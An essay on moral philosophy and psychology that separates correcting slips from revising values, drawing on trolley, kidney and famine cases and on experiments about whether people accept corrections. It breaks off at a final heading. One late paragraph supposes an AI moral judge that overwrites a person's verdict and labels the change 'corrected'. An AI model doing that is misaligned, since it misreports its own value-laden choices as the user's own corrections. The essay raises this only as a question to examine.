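# Correcting Slips in Moral Judgment and Debunking Moral Intuitions: Where One Ends and the Other Begins

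## Two ways to change a moral verdict

A moral verdict is a judgment about a particular case, such as that this lie was wrong or that this patient ought to have the kidney. Moral philosophers use verdicts to test general theories, roughly as scientists use observations, and they have long disagreed about when they may throw one out. Sometimes a person has misapplied standards she already holds, because she was tired or misread the question, and she would thank anyone who pointed it out. At other times a critic wants her to give up a verdict she still finds convincing, on the ground that evolution, emotion, or a trivial detail of the case produced it. The critic will usually say that he too is only correcting a mistake, and moral philosophers disagree about whether he is entitled to say so. The question now matters in practice too, because people ask AI systems for moral advice and researchers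 train such systems on people's moral choices.

Helen, a hypothetical person, makes three pairs of moral judgments. On Monday a researcher describes two patients who need the only available kidney, and she picks the one with young children. On Thursday she reads the same descriptions and picks the other, who has waited longer. She also thinks a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but may not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although either way one person dies and five live. And she thinks she must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but that it is fine to send no money to save a child in a distant famine.

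A *slip*, or performance error, is a verdict that departs from a person's own standards because something interfered with applying them. Repairing a slip leaves those standards unchanged, whereas a *revision of values* changes them. If Helen cares about waiting time and misread "nine years" as "one year", pointing out the mistake repairs a slip. If she comes to think that waiting time should not count at all, she has revised her values. Such a revision may be a very good thing. People who grew up approving of slavery and came to reject it revised their values, and they were right. But nobody could rightly have told them that they had merely misapplied their existing beliefs unless that was true.

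The distinction has a model in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, what she says on a given occasion. A speaker who knows the grammar can still give a singular subject a plural verb, and she will recognize the mistake when she hears a recording. *Morality and Cognitive Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the work of some theorists who apply Chomsky's model to morality and suppose that people have an innate capacity for moral judgment, which each culture then shapes. One can use the distinction without accepting that hypothesis. The comparison is imperfect because no authority on English stands above its competent speakers, whereas many philosophers think that all competent moral judges could be wrong.

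### The same case on two days

Helen's change of mind about the kidney is ordinary. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas (cases in which one person's death would save five) twice, about a week apart. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average 14% of them crossed the midpoint between sessions, with a range from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and slightly over half crossed it on at least one dilemma. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar rates for kidney decisions in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked some 400 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and hid six repeated pairs among the rest. Participants changed their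 answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time.

Someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, having learned nothing in between, seems to owe an explanation, whereas a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next has made no error, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong remark. Incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Helen may, however, have found the two patients so evenly matched that she chose almost at random, in which case she had no firm verdict to contradict. This is probably true of a good part of the instability. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of a patient, and found that participants changed their answers most often when those weights nearly balanced.

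The alternative explanation is that people thought again and found reasons to change their judgments. To look for signs of this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third session. A considered change of mind ought to last, but people who had changed their judgments between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change them again. Only about a sixth of the shifts came from people who reported changing their minds after reflection or conversation. The researchers allow that some of the shifts may be measurement error, since people may not take a survey question as seriously as a real decision.

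Correcting Helen here asks very little of the person who does it. He can show her both answers and ask which she meant. He needs no opinion about who deserves kidneys. But he can't tell from the conflict alone which answer is the slip, and if he picks one for her he has gone beyond pointing out an inconsistency. Effects of wording raise the same difficulty. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, one group chose between saving 200 of 600 sick people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group had the same options in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. People preferred the certain option by three to one in the wording about saving, and the other group showed almost exactly the reverse preference. Since the wording makes no moral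 difference, at least one of the two responses must be mistaken. That leaves open which. (It also leaves open whether any single participant would have contradicted herself, as nobody answered both versions.)

Psychologists once seemed to have found many distractions that affect moral judgment, but much of that evidence has not held up, so it is hard to identify a bad answer by finding the distraction that caused it. The Encyclopedia lists sticky tables and bitter drinks among the things that make people judge more harshly. Knobe (2020), who had believed such findings himself, reports in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* that the supposed effects of washing one's hands, drinking something disgusting and being next to a hand sanitizer all failed to replicate. Anyone who wants to attribute Helen's Thursday answer to the state of her desk therefore needs evidence about Helen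 in particular.

Not every drift in a person's answers is a slip. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. If they grew tired and stopped reading, their later answers are slips. But they may instead have worked out, over a couple of hundred choices, what they thought mattered, and then the later answers are the better record of what they value. We can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to collect people's reasons as well.

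### The switch and the footbridge

Helen's trolley verdicts are about two cases that moral philosophers and psychologists have used for decades. Philippa Foot invented the original trolley case, in which the driver must choose between tracks, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the two cases that became standard.

In the *switch case*, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. You are a passer-by standing next to a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will run onto a side track and kill one workman there. If you do nothing, it will kill the five.

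The *footbridge case* has the same trolley and the same five workmen, but you are on a bridge over the track, and a very large man is standing next to you. The only way to save the five is to push him off the bridge into the trolley's path. He will die, but his body will stop the trolley.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she asked said one may not push the man. Larger samples are less unanimous. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would act in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The visitors chose to take part and leaned heavily towards young, educated men, so these percentages are a poor guide to what people in general think. It is harder to dismiss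 the finding that, in every one of the 42 countries, more people would throw the switch than push.

Awad and colleagues point to two differences between the cases. The man on the bridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the death of the workman on the side track is a side effect, since the rescue would work just as well without him. Pushing the man also takes bodily force. A third case, the *loop*, partly separates these two differences. The side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them from the other side if the workman's body did not stop it. His body is now needed to save them, but nobody has to touch him. The figure for the loop was 72%, between the other two.

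Refusing to push is a *duty-based*, or deontological, verdict because it forbids the act whatever the balance of outcomes. Throwing the switch is an *outcome-based*, or consequentialist, verdict because it favors the better total outcome. These labels describe verdicts, and we can infer little from them about the people who hold those verdicts. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) observes that nearly all duty-based theorists agree that the driver in Foot's case may turn the trolley, so Helen's approval of the switch doesn't make her a consequentialist. Berker also notes that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, whose experiments figure in most of the later argument, tested the driver's version of the case and not the bystander's. A driver who does nothing kills the five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die, and some philosophers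 think this difference matters a good deal.

Both of Helen's verdicts are *moral intuitions*, meaning verdicts on a case that seem right without being inferred from a principle or anything else. Philosophers use the word more narrowly than psychologists who apply it to any quick gut feeling, and an intuition in the philosophers' sense can persist after hours of reflection.

The usual charge against Helen is inconsistency, since the numbers are the same in both cases. But verdicts on two different cases conflict only given some standard that treats the cases alike. If Helen holds that one should always act so that the fewest people die, her refusal to push departs from her own standard and may be a slip, but nothing so far shows that she holds this. Thomson offers a different standard, on which the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people by means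 that infringe nobody's rights. Turning a trolley onto a track does not in itself wrong anyone, whereas toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. On this standard Helen got both cases right. Thomson adds that she does not find it clear why there should be a special permission for redirecting threats, so a critic can still complain that the principle fits the verdicts without explaining them. That is a fair objection to the theory, but it doesn't show that Helen made a slip.

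Thomson later changed her mind. By 2008, as Berker reports, she held that the driver may turn the trolley and the bystander may not. She had argued at length for her 1985 verdict, so it was not a lapse of attention. In the same article, she had written that people who felt uneasy about the bystander's act were right to. One could say that she ended up applying a standard she had held all along, or that she gave one up, and I doubt that her published arguments alone would settle which.

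### The child nearby and the child far away

The pond example comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during a refugee crisis in Bengal. Singer started from a principle he expected most readers to accept: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. That is why we ought to pull the child out of the pond, even if it muddies our clothes. But the principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so Helen ought to send the money too, and is wrong to regard it as optional charity.

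Whether this corrects a slip depends on what Helen already accepts. Singer argues that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality cannot treat a person as less important merely because he is far away. If Helen accepts such a principle, and on reflection can find no reason except distance for treating the two children differently, then her verdict about the distant child violates her own standards and Singer's argument corrects a slip. But she may doubt that her money would arrive, a worry which Singer thinks modern relief organisations have largely removed. Or she may believe that people owe more to their neighbours than to strangers, and see no mistake in that. To her, Singer is proposing a revision of values. He is open about this, since he does not claim to be morally neutral and says that the way people in fact judge has nothing to do with whether his conclusion is valid.

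Singer's principle, in the stronger form he prefers, also implies that under present conditions we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. Many people who agree that we should save the child in the pond will reject this conclusion, and will give up the principle instead of changing their lives. Once Helen sees the conflict, she can restore consistency either by giving up the principle or by accepting what it implies, and the need for consistency gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

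### Corrections that start from the cause

So far, everyone trying to correct Helen has appealed to something else she believes. A *debunking argument* is instead an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true, as when a man believes he will win the lottery because a fortune cookie said so. Greene argues this way about the footbridge. He thinks the intuition against pushing comes from an emotional reaction to harm done at close quarters, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* quotes his description of that reaction as a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history". Berker thinks the brain research adds nothing to this argument, which rests on an ordinary moral claim about which features of a case matter. If he is right, Helen can reject that claim without misunderstanding any science.

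How far a debunker can go also depends on what makes a moral verdict true. *Objectivism* is the view that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If objectivism is right, Helen and everyone she knows may be mistaken about the footbridge, and someone could be right to call her verdict false even if she would never accept the correction. On an *attitude-dependent view*, people's attitudes determine moral truth, either the attitudes they actually have or the ones they would have if they were better informed and more consistent. A critic who holds such a view has to find the error somewhere in those attitudes.

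Finally, suppose the corrector is an AI judge, a system that gives or reviews moral verdicts for people. Keswani and colleagues ask which of a person's changing preferences such a system ought to follow: the earlier, the later, some mixture, or none of them. They answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or involved adopting new values, and the same holds when the system makes the change. An AI judge could show Helen her two answers about the kidney and let her choose. It could also replace her verdict on the footbridge with the outcome-based one, explain that evolution had misled her, and label both changes "corrected". An obvious check is to show Helen the conflict with her own standards and ask whether she accepts the change, though people accept and refuse things for many reasons. Which changes can the AI judge present as Helen's own corrections, and which take a side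 between rival views of right and wrong, or of what morality is?

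## A test for slips: would the person accept the correction?

The natural way to find out whether Helen would call a change to her verdict a correction is to ask her. Under the *endorsement test*, a change corrects a slip only if the person accepts it after being shown how her verdict conflicts with her own standards. The test has five steps.

1. Ask the person for her standards, in general terms.
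2. Ask for her verdicts on particular cases.
3. Look for a standard and a set of verdicts that cannot all stand together.
4. Show her the standard and the verdicts side by side, and explain the conflict without hinting at which of them ought to give way.
5. Record whether she changes the verdict, changes the standard, or keeps both.

A correction shows a slip only if the person changes her verdict in response. Suppose Helen has said that the patient who has waited longer should get the kidney, and a researcher points out that on Monday she chose the one who had waited less. If she says she mixed up the patients and changes Monday's answer, the researcher has found a slip. Suppose she has also said that one should always do whatever leaves the fewest people dead. When she sees that this requires pushing the man off the bridge, she still judges that pushing him is wrong and takes back the principle,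 which she now thinks she stated too broadly. Changing her verdict to fit the principle would have held her to something she no longer accepts. Finally, she may agree that distance doesn't matter in itself and that she has no other reason for treating the distant child differently, yet still change nothing. She may be weak-willed, or she may sense an exception that she can't yet put into words.

It matters that Helen states her standards before anyone shows her the conflict. If the corrector brings his own standard and explains that she has broken it, she may give in out of embarrassment, and he won't learn whether she already held it.

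### Savage, Rawls and Gilboa

The statistician Leonard Savage applied something like this test to himself. In the early 1950s he answered two questions about gambles, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and his answers violated one of Savage's own axioms of rational choice. After thinking it over, he changed one answer and said he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought that in a subtler sense they could be.

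In moral philosophy the idea comes mainly from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed testing principles against a person's *considered judgments*, the ones she makes when nothing is distorting her sense of justice. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This filter depends only on the circumstances of the judgment, so it can be applied without asking the person whether she still accepts what she said. She then compares her considered judgments with principles that might account for them. Where they conflict, she sometimes gives up the judgment and sometimes changes the principle, until the two fit together in what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Either change counts as progress for his purposes, but someone who claims to have corrected a slip has to keep track of which one she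 made.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa used this idea to define irrationality in 2010. He proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if she regrets it after someone explains the analysis to her. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this makes rationality subjective, since one person may withdraw a choice that another still defends after the same explanation. Gilboa was asking how economists should respond to experiments in which people violated every axiom of the classical theory of choice. Economists could change the theory to fit people's behavior or try to persuade people to follow the theory. If people change their choices after hearing the case for the theory, it can still serve as a guide to what they themselves want.

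### Six rules for choosing between lotteries

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran perhaps the cleanest version of the test, using lotteries, where real money gives people a reason to answer carefully. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The standards were six axioms from the theory of choice under risk, and the cases were choices such as one between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10.

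In the first part, subjects saw each axiom as a picture in which colored circles stood for lotteries. They knew only that the prizes lay between $0 and $30. For each axiom, they decided whether to adopt it as a rule that would choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if a subject adopted transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C, the experimenters would automatically give her A rather than C when the choice between those two came up for payment. The experimenters told subjects to turn a rule down if they could think of situations where it would not give them their favorite option. People generally dislike having someone else choose for them, so adopting a rule is a fairly strong sign of wanting to follow it.

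In the second part, the subjects faced 33 choices, which the experimenters had picked because similar questions had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. In the third, the computer showed each subject every conflict between a rule she had adopted and the choices she had made, and explained what she would have chosen by following the rule. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions might determine her payment.

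About 85% of subjects adopted each rule. They broke it 30% of the time, and subjects who had not adopted it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In 468 cases, a subject's choices conflicted with a rule she had adopted. She changed her choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in 37%. (In the remaining 3% she changed both, or changed her choices and was still inconsistent.) Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they are careful not to claim this of violations in general.

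The totals conceal large differences between the rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Adopted it | Changed choices | Gave up rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
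| Branch independence | Keep your preference when the experimenter swaps an outcome that both lotteries share for another shared outcome | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose A mixed with C over B mixed with C in the same proportions | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

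Consistency is the rule that Helen broke over the kidney. Subjects who contradicted themselves in this way usually changed an answer, and none gave up the rule. Dominance was the most popular rule, but it was also the one for which people least often corrected their choices. In one question, lottery A paid $9.75 with a probability of 85%, $9 with 5% and $1.25 with 10%. Lottery B paid $9.75 with 90%, $1.50 with 5% and $1.25 with 5%. B is the same as A except that one 5% slice rises from $9 to $9.75 and another from $1.25 to $1.50, so B is plainly better. Yet 59 people who had adopted the dominance rule chose A, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix. After seeing the conflict, 20 switched to B, 11 gave up the rule, and 27 kept both the rule and their choice.

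Those 27 probably did not follow the explanation or could not be bothered, since it is hard to believe that they had a considered objection to B. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some sign of fatigue: subjects left 31% of conflicts standing at their first opportunity to revise choices under a given rule and 40% at the last. That gap may be due to chance, but it was much larger, 33% against 65%, in a version where subjects adopted more rules because choosing for themselves cost $1. So a person's refusal to change her verdict does not prove that the verdict was sound by her standards. The test requires that she understand the conflict, and showing it to her on a screen does not guarantee that she does.

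Gilboa and two colleagues have argued that there can be a better reason for keeping both: someone may want to follow a rule in general and still prefer to depart from it in a particular decision. Whether people treat conflicts among their moral verdicts as these subjects treated their lotteries is a separate question, which psychologists have also tested.

### Whether asking steers the answer

Subjects who see a rule beside their own choices that break it may feel that the experimenter wants them to obey the rule. To measure this effect, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six *control axioms*, each the opposite of a real one. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Subjects adopted only about 10% of these, so they were not simply accepting every rule. Their choices conflicted with a control axiom they had adopted in 124 cases.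 When subjects made the two agree, they did so by changing their choices 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the real axioms.

That comparison favors the real axioms, but 36% is a high rate of deference to silly rules. In a shorter online experiment with 500 participants, which tested only the independence axiom, three quarters adopted independence and one quarter adopted its opposite. Participants then changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. If accepting a correction were enough to show a slip, those who changed their choices to fit the opposite rule would have been slipping when they failed to reverse their own preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck plausibly attribute the result to noisier answers online and to the complexity of independence. They also found that people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection (puzzles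 whose first, tempting answer is wrong) changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule. High scorers did the two about equally often. The low scorers may have been more firmly attached to independence, or readier to trust the rule over their own judgment.

The wording of the instructions may also have encouraged people to adopt the rules. The instructions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck reproduce, explain mixtures with a sample rule: if you like black more than gray, take a mixture of black and gray over gray alone. They also include the sentence "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule". The sample rule is a special case of independence in which the third lottery is the same as the worse of the other two. One encouraging sentence can hardly explain an adoption rate of 83%, but the fourth step of the test forbids this kind of hint.

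Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) have since checked these results in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reran the original analysis on the original data and got the same numbers, then compared each axiom with its opposite. Subjects were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the real axiom than its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, the team found no good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes. The result for consistency may only reflect how few people adopted its opposite, since the original data contain just seven conflicts with it. In a new, preregistered online experiment with 451 people, the team tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects. They suspect that people cannot see their violations of the more complex rules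 and so fail to correct them. Of 86 later papers the team examined, 55 cite the original paper for the general view that violations are mistakes or that people will revise them.

Herweg and colleagues think the original design biased people towards the axioms, so they changed it. They left out the control axioms, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one. They called the rules "choice assistants". Subjects reviewed all their choices under each axiom together, including those that did not violate it, so that someone who kept breaking a rule could notice the pattern and take it as a reason against the rule.

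They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one question, the first lottery pays €30 with a probability of 20% and €9 with 42%, while the second pays €30 with 20% and €9 with 38%. Both otherwise pay nothing, so the first is better by the dominance rule. But one random number settles both lotteries, and there is a 20% chance that it pays €30 on the second and nothing on the first. Someone who hates to learn what she has missed may prefer the second lottery and see no error in that preference.

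A study of 237 subjects at the University of Bonn found the opposite. Among violations that the researchers could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, with the subject ending up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 30% were mistakes, which the subject corrected while endorsing the axiom. Another 112 subjects saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, and the proportions were much the same for the three axioms that anyone broke.

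In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who violate the axioms would want to hand their choices to someone who decides rationally for them. The first part of the experiment tests this directly, because adopting an axiom means letting it decide. On average, 61% of the Bonn subjects adopted a given axiom, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. This is well below the 85% in Ohio. But a person may want to satisfy a rule and still prefer to make her own choices, so willingness to delegate is only a rough measure of her standards.

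The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied what people do when they have adopted a rule and then break it. Herweg and colleagues counted everyone who broke a rule, including people who never wanted it. Their percentages imply about 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. In only about 49 of the 167 had the subject first adopted the axiom and then dropped it. In the other 118 or so, the choice never conflicted with the subject's own standards, and the endorsement test would have stopped at the third step. Excluding those cases and two mistakes by people who had not adopted the axiom at first leaves 71 corrected choices and 49 abandoned rules. That is 59% in favor of the rule, compared with 79% in the original experiment, and neither figure includes people who kept both the rule and the choice that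 broke it. The redesign therefore weakened the case for treating violations as slips, though by less than a drop from 79% to 30% would suggest. It also showed the risk of assuming that everyone shares the axioms. A corrector who did so without asking would have changed the choices in all 118 or so cases to fit a rule the subjects had rejected.

### Whether there is a rational person inside to ask

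The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the notion of error behind much of this research. Behavioral economists who want to help people often assume that each person has an inner rational agent with settled, consistent preferences, and that removing psychological distortions would reveal what the person really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. They imagine a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited powers of reasoning, he may simply feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has made no mistake in reasoning, so there is no reason to expect that a better reasoner inside him would always choose the same dessert.

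The endorsement test doesn't need the inner agent. It relies on the answer of the actual person, with her usual limitations, and she may keep both the rule and the choice that breaks it. It assumes only that she has some standards and can recognize when she has departed from them. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly take no position on where mistakes come from, but they assume that a subject's revised choices express her preferences better than the original ones, because by then she knows more. The objection has some force against this assumption. If she had no preference to begin with, the revised choice may be a new decision rather than the recovery of an old one. One of their participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This person seems to have used the rule to settle open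 questions.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reasonable person's preferences can have such gaps. Suppose Helen gives each year that a kidney would add to a patient's life between two and three times the weight of a year on the waiting list, but has never settled on an exact weight, *w*. One patient would gain five years and has waited five. The other would gain four and has waited six. The first patient scores 5*w* + 5 and the second 4*w* + 6, so the first is ahead by *w* − 1, which is positive for any *w* between two and three. If the second patient had instead waited seven and a half years, the difference would be *w* − 2.5, which could be positive or negative depending on the exact value of *w*. Helen could then choose one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, and both choices would be consistent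 with her values.

Some people switch between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving all 600 when the choice is reworded. This shows a mistake only if their values rank one program above the other. McKenzie and colleagues report that people often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently under the two wordings, and that hearing arguments on both sides does little to change their minds.

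Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the popular consistency rule with pairs of lotteries that earlier subjects had found nearly equal in value, so subjects who changed one answer to match the other may have hardly cared about the choice. They accepted the correction, and it didn't conflict with their values, but neither original answer need have been a slip. Incomplete standards cannot excuse Helen, however, if she calls an act wrong on Monday and permissible on Thursday, because they would only have entitled her to say that she didn't know.

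### Accepting a correction before and after an argument

So far the person has seen only her own standards and verdicts, but an experimenter can also give her reasons she has not considered. Her endorsement is *thin* if she accepts the change given her current standards, and *thick* if she accepts it after hearing new arguments. Rawls likewise distinguished between showing a person only principles that roughly match her existing judgments and showing her every plausible principle with the philosophical arguments for it. The first smooths out irregularities in her sense of justice, while the second may change it radically.

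Thin and thick endorsement can give different results for the same choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran something close to the thin test. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had instead given people written arguments for and against their choices in problems like Allais's, and found that few revised them to fit Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle, a relative of independence, holds that an outcome you will get whichever option you take should not affect your choice between them. Slovic and Tversky had only 29 subjects and no real stakes. But Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with more people and real payments, and as Herweg and colleagues describe their results, subjects violated the principle systematically after reading the arguments but not before. Some of these people had followed the principle at first and abandoned it on reflection. The contrast with Nielsen and Rehbeck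 is limited, because their subjects were also reluctant to correct violations of independence.

Neither result is more genuine than the other, but only thin endorsement identifies slips. Suppose Helen believes that she owes more to her neighbors than to strangers, then reads Singer, finds him convincing, and begins sending money abroad. She now endorses the change wholeheartedly, and may be embarrassed by her old view, but she has revised her values rather than corrected a slip. The people who came to reject slavery would have passed the thick test too. Thick endorsement shows that a person is glad of a change after hearing certain arguments, and it depends on which arguments she heard and who chose them. The thin test takes a person's present standards as given, so it gives no grounds for correcting someone who applies cruel standards without a slip.

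It can be hard to tell where explaining a conflict ends and arguing for a new standard begins. A workable boundary is that the explanation should rely only on the facts of the case, logic, and premises about what matters that the person already accepts. If Helen learns that her money would in fact reach the distant child, she may change her verdict without changing her standards. But telling her that distance is irrelevant introduces a new standard unless she believed that before the conversation. An AI judge can find out by asking her about distance without mentioning the famine, but only before it gives its verdict and reasons.

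## What people do when shown that their moral verdicts conflict

Psychologists have tried parts of the endorsement test on moral cases. They picked cases on which each participant's verdicts were likely to conflict. The participants usually had no money at stake and, unlike the people choosing between lotteries, had not adopted a rule beforehand.

A 2026 conference paper, *Fallible but improvable*, reports an experiment of this kind with 1,313 people, which followed a pilot with 148 and an exploratory study with 451. The researchers chose five pairs of cases they considered morally equivalent. Participants judged the cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again in one of three ways. One group again saw each case on its own screen, and a second saw the two cases of each pair together. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first reviewed their earlier answers and said whether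 these were consistent.

In the first round, people gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. A gap of one point was enough to count, and the average gap was about 1.7 points, so many of these conflicts were milder than calling the same act wrong on Monday and permissible on Thursday. In the second round, 63% of the gaps narrowed, including 46% that closed completely, while 30% stayed the same and 7% widened.

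| Second round | Gaps that narrowed | Gaps that closed | Average fall in a person's total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Same screen | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Same screen, after checking one's own answers | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Some gaps would have narrowed even if people had answered partly at random, because a pair with a large gap in one round tends to have a smaller one in the next. But random answering would not reduce the total inconsistency across all pairs, which fell from 5.1 to 3.7 points, out of a possible 25, even in the group that never saw two cases side by side. So people seem to make their answers more consistent when they can answer again, and more so when the conflict is easy to see.

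Asking people to check their own answers is the closest thing here to the fourth step of the endorsement test, and it made surprisingly little difference. The last group's advantage over the second could be due to chance. People who admitted they had been inconsistent were more likely to reduce the inconsistency, but some admitted it and changed nothing, and others removed the inconsistency without admitting it.

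Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about slips. First, the researchers decided which cases were equivalent, so a participant who saw a morally important difference between them had no reason to change her answers. Second, they measured only the distance between the two answers. Suppose someone rates an act 2 in one case and 5 in the other. She can make her ratings match by choosing 2 for both, 5 for both, or something in between. Each change improves the measure equally, although she may end up approving of the act or condemning it.

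### Two emergencies at once

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman, Tsay and Cushman (2017) studied the direction in which people revise their verdicts, using two cases that most people treat differently. In the *divert* case, a switch sends a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the *drop* case, a switch opens a trap door and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, which kills him and saves five. Nobody touches anyone in either case, so the main difference is that only the man's death is a means of saving the others.

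In the first experiment, 300 participants recruited online each read the divert case, the drop case, or a combined version in which both emergencies were under way and there was time to throw only one switch. When shown a single case, 75.5% of those who read the divert case would divert, and 41% of those who read the drop case would drop. In the combined version, only 18% chose to divert, while 45% chose to drop and 37% did nothing.

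The fall from 75.5% to 18% exaggerates the change, because someone who would throw either switch has a good reason to choose the trap door when she can throw only one. It saves five people rather than three, and she can choose it while still approving of diverting. If we assume that everyone willing to drop a man to save five would also divert a boxcar to save three, the results for the separate cases imply that 41% of people would do either, 34% would only divert, and 25% would do neither. Helen is in the group that would only divert. The table gives estimates made the same way for a second experiment, in which 201 people said what they would do and 309 others said what they should do.

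| Sample | Judged | Drop | Divert only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Separately (estimated) | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| | Together | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Second, "would" | Separately (estimated) | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| | Together | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Second, "should" | Separately (estimated) | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| | Together | 46% | 19% | 36% |

Helen's group shrinks by about half in all three samples. The share of people who do nothing grows more than the share who drop the man, although in the "should" version the growth could be due to chance. Each condition had different people, so the data don't show any individual changing their mind. Still, the comparison suggests that when people with Helen's pair of verdicts give one up, they more often give up the outcome-based one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that consistency alone will bring people round to pushing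 the man off the bridge.

People may also do nothing to avoid a hard choice. In the second experiment, people who judged the cases together then had to choose again as if their first option were unavailable. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 dropped the man and 20 diverted the boxcar. If they had been firmly committed to duty-based rules, we might expect more of them to divert the boxcar, since that death was only a side effect. In a third experiment, with 330 people, those who read one case rated diverting as more moral than dropping, by 6.0 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale, while those who compared the two acts directly leaned slightly towards dropping. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in six studies with 719 people in all, where the act people judged more moral could depend on how the experimenter asked. The way a corrector presents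 a conflict can therefore influence how the person resolves it.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who compare two cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are both easy to state, and each leads to the same verdict in both cases. The principle that fits Helen's verdicts is harder to state. This principle, the *doctrine of double effect*, forbids harming someone as a means to a good end but sometimes permits the same harm as a side effect. In earlier research by Cushman and others, most people who had judged such cases differently could not justify the difference, and only a small minority clearly appealed to this doctrine.

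That is a problem for the endorsement test, which begins by asking people for their standards. Helen may follow the doctrine without being able to state it, as fluent speakers follow rules of grammar. In that case both her verdicts are correct by her own standards. But when she sees them side by side and can't explain the difference, she may withdraw one, and the corrector will wrongly record a slip. Alternatively, she may hold no such standard, and her verdicts may fit the doctrine by accident. Her inability to state the doctrine is poor evidence of whether she holds it.

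### When the principle gives way

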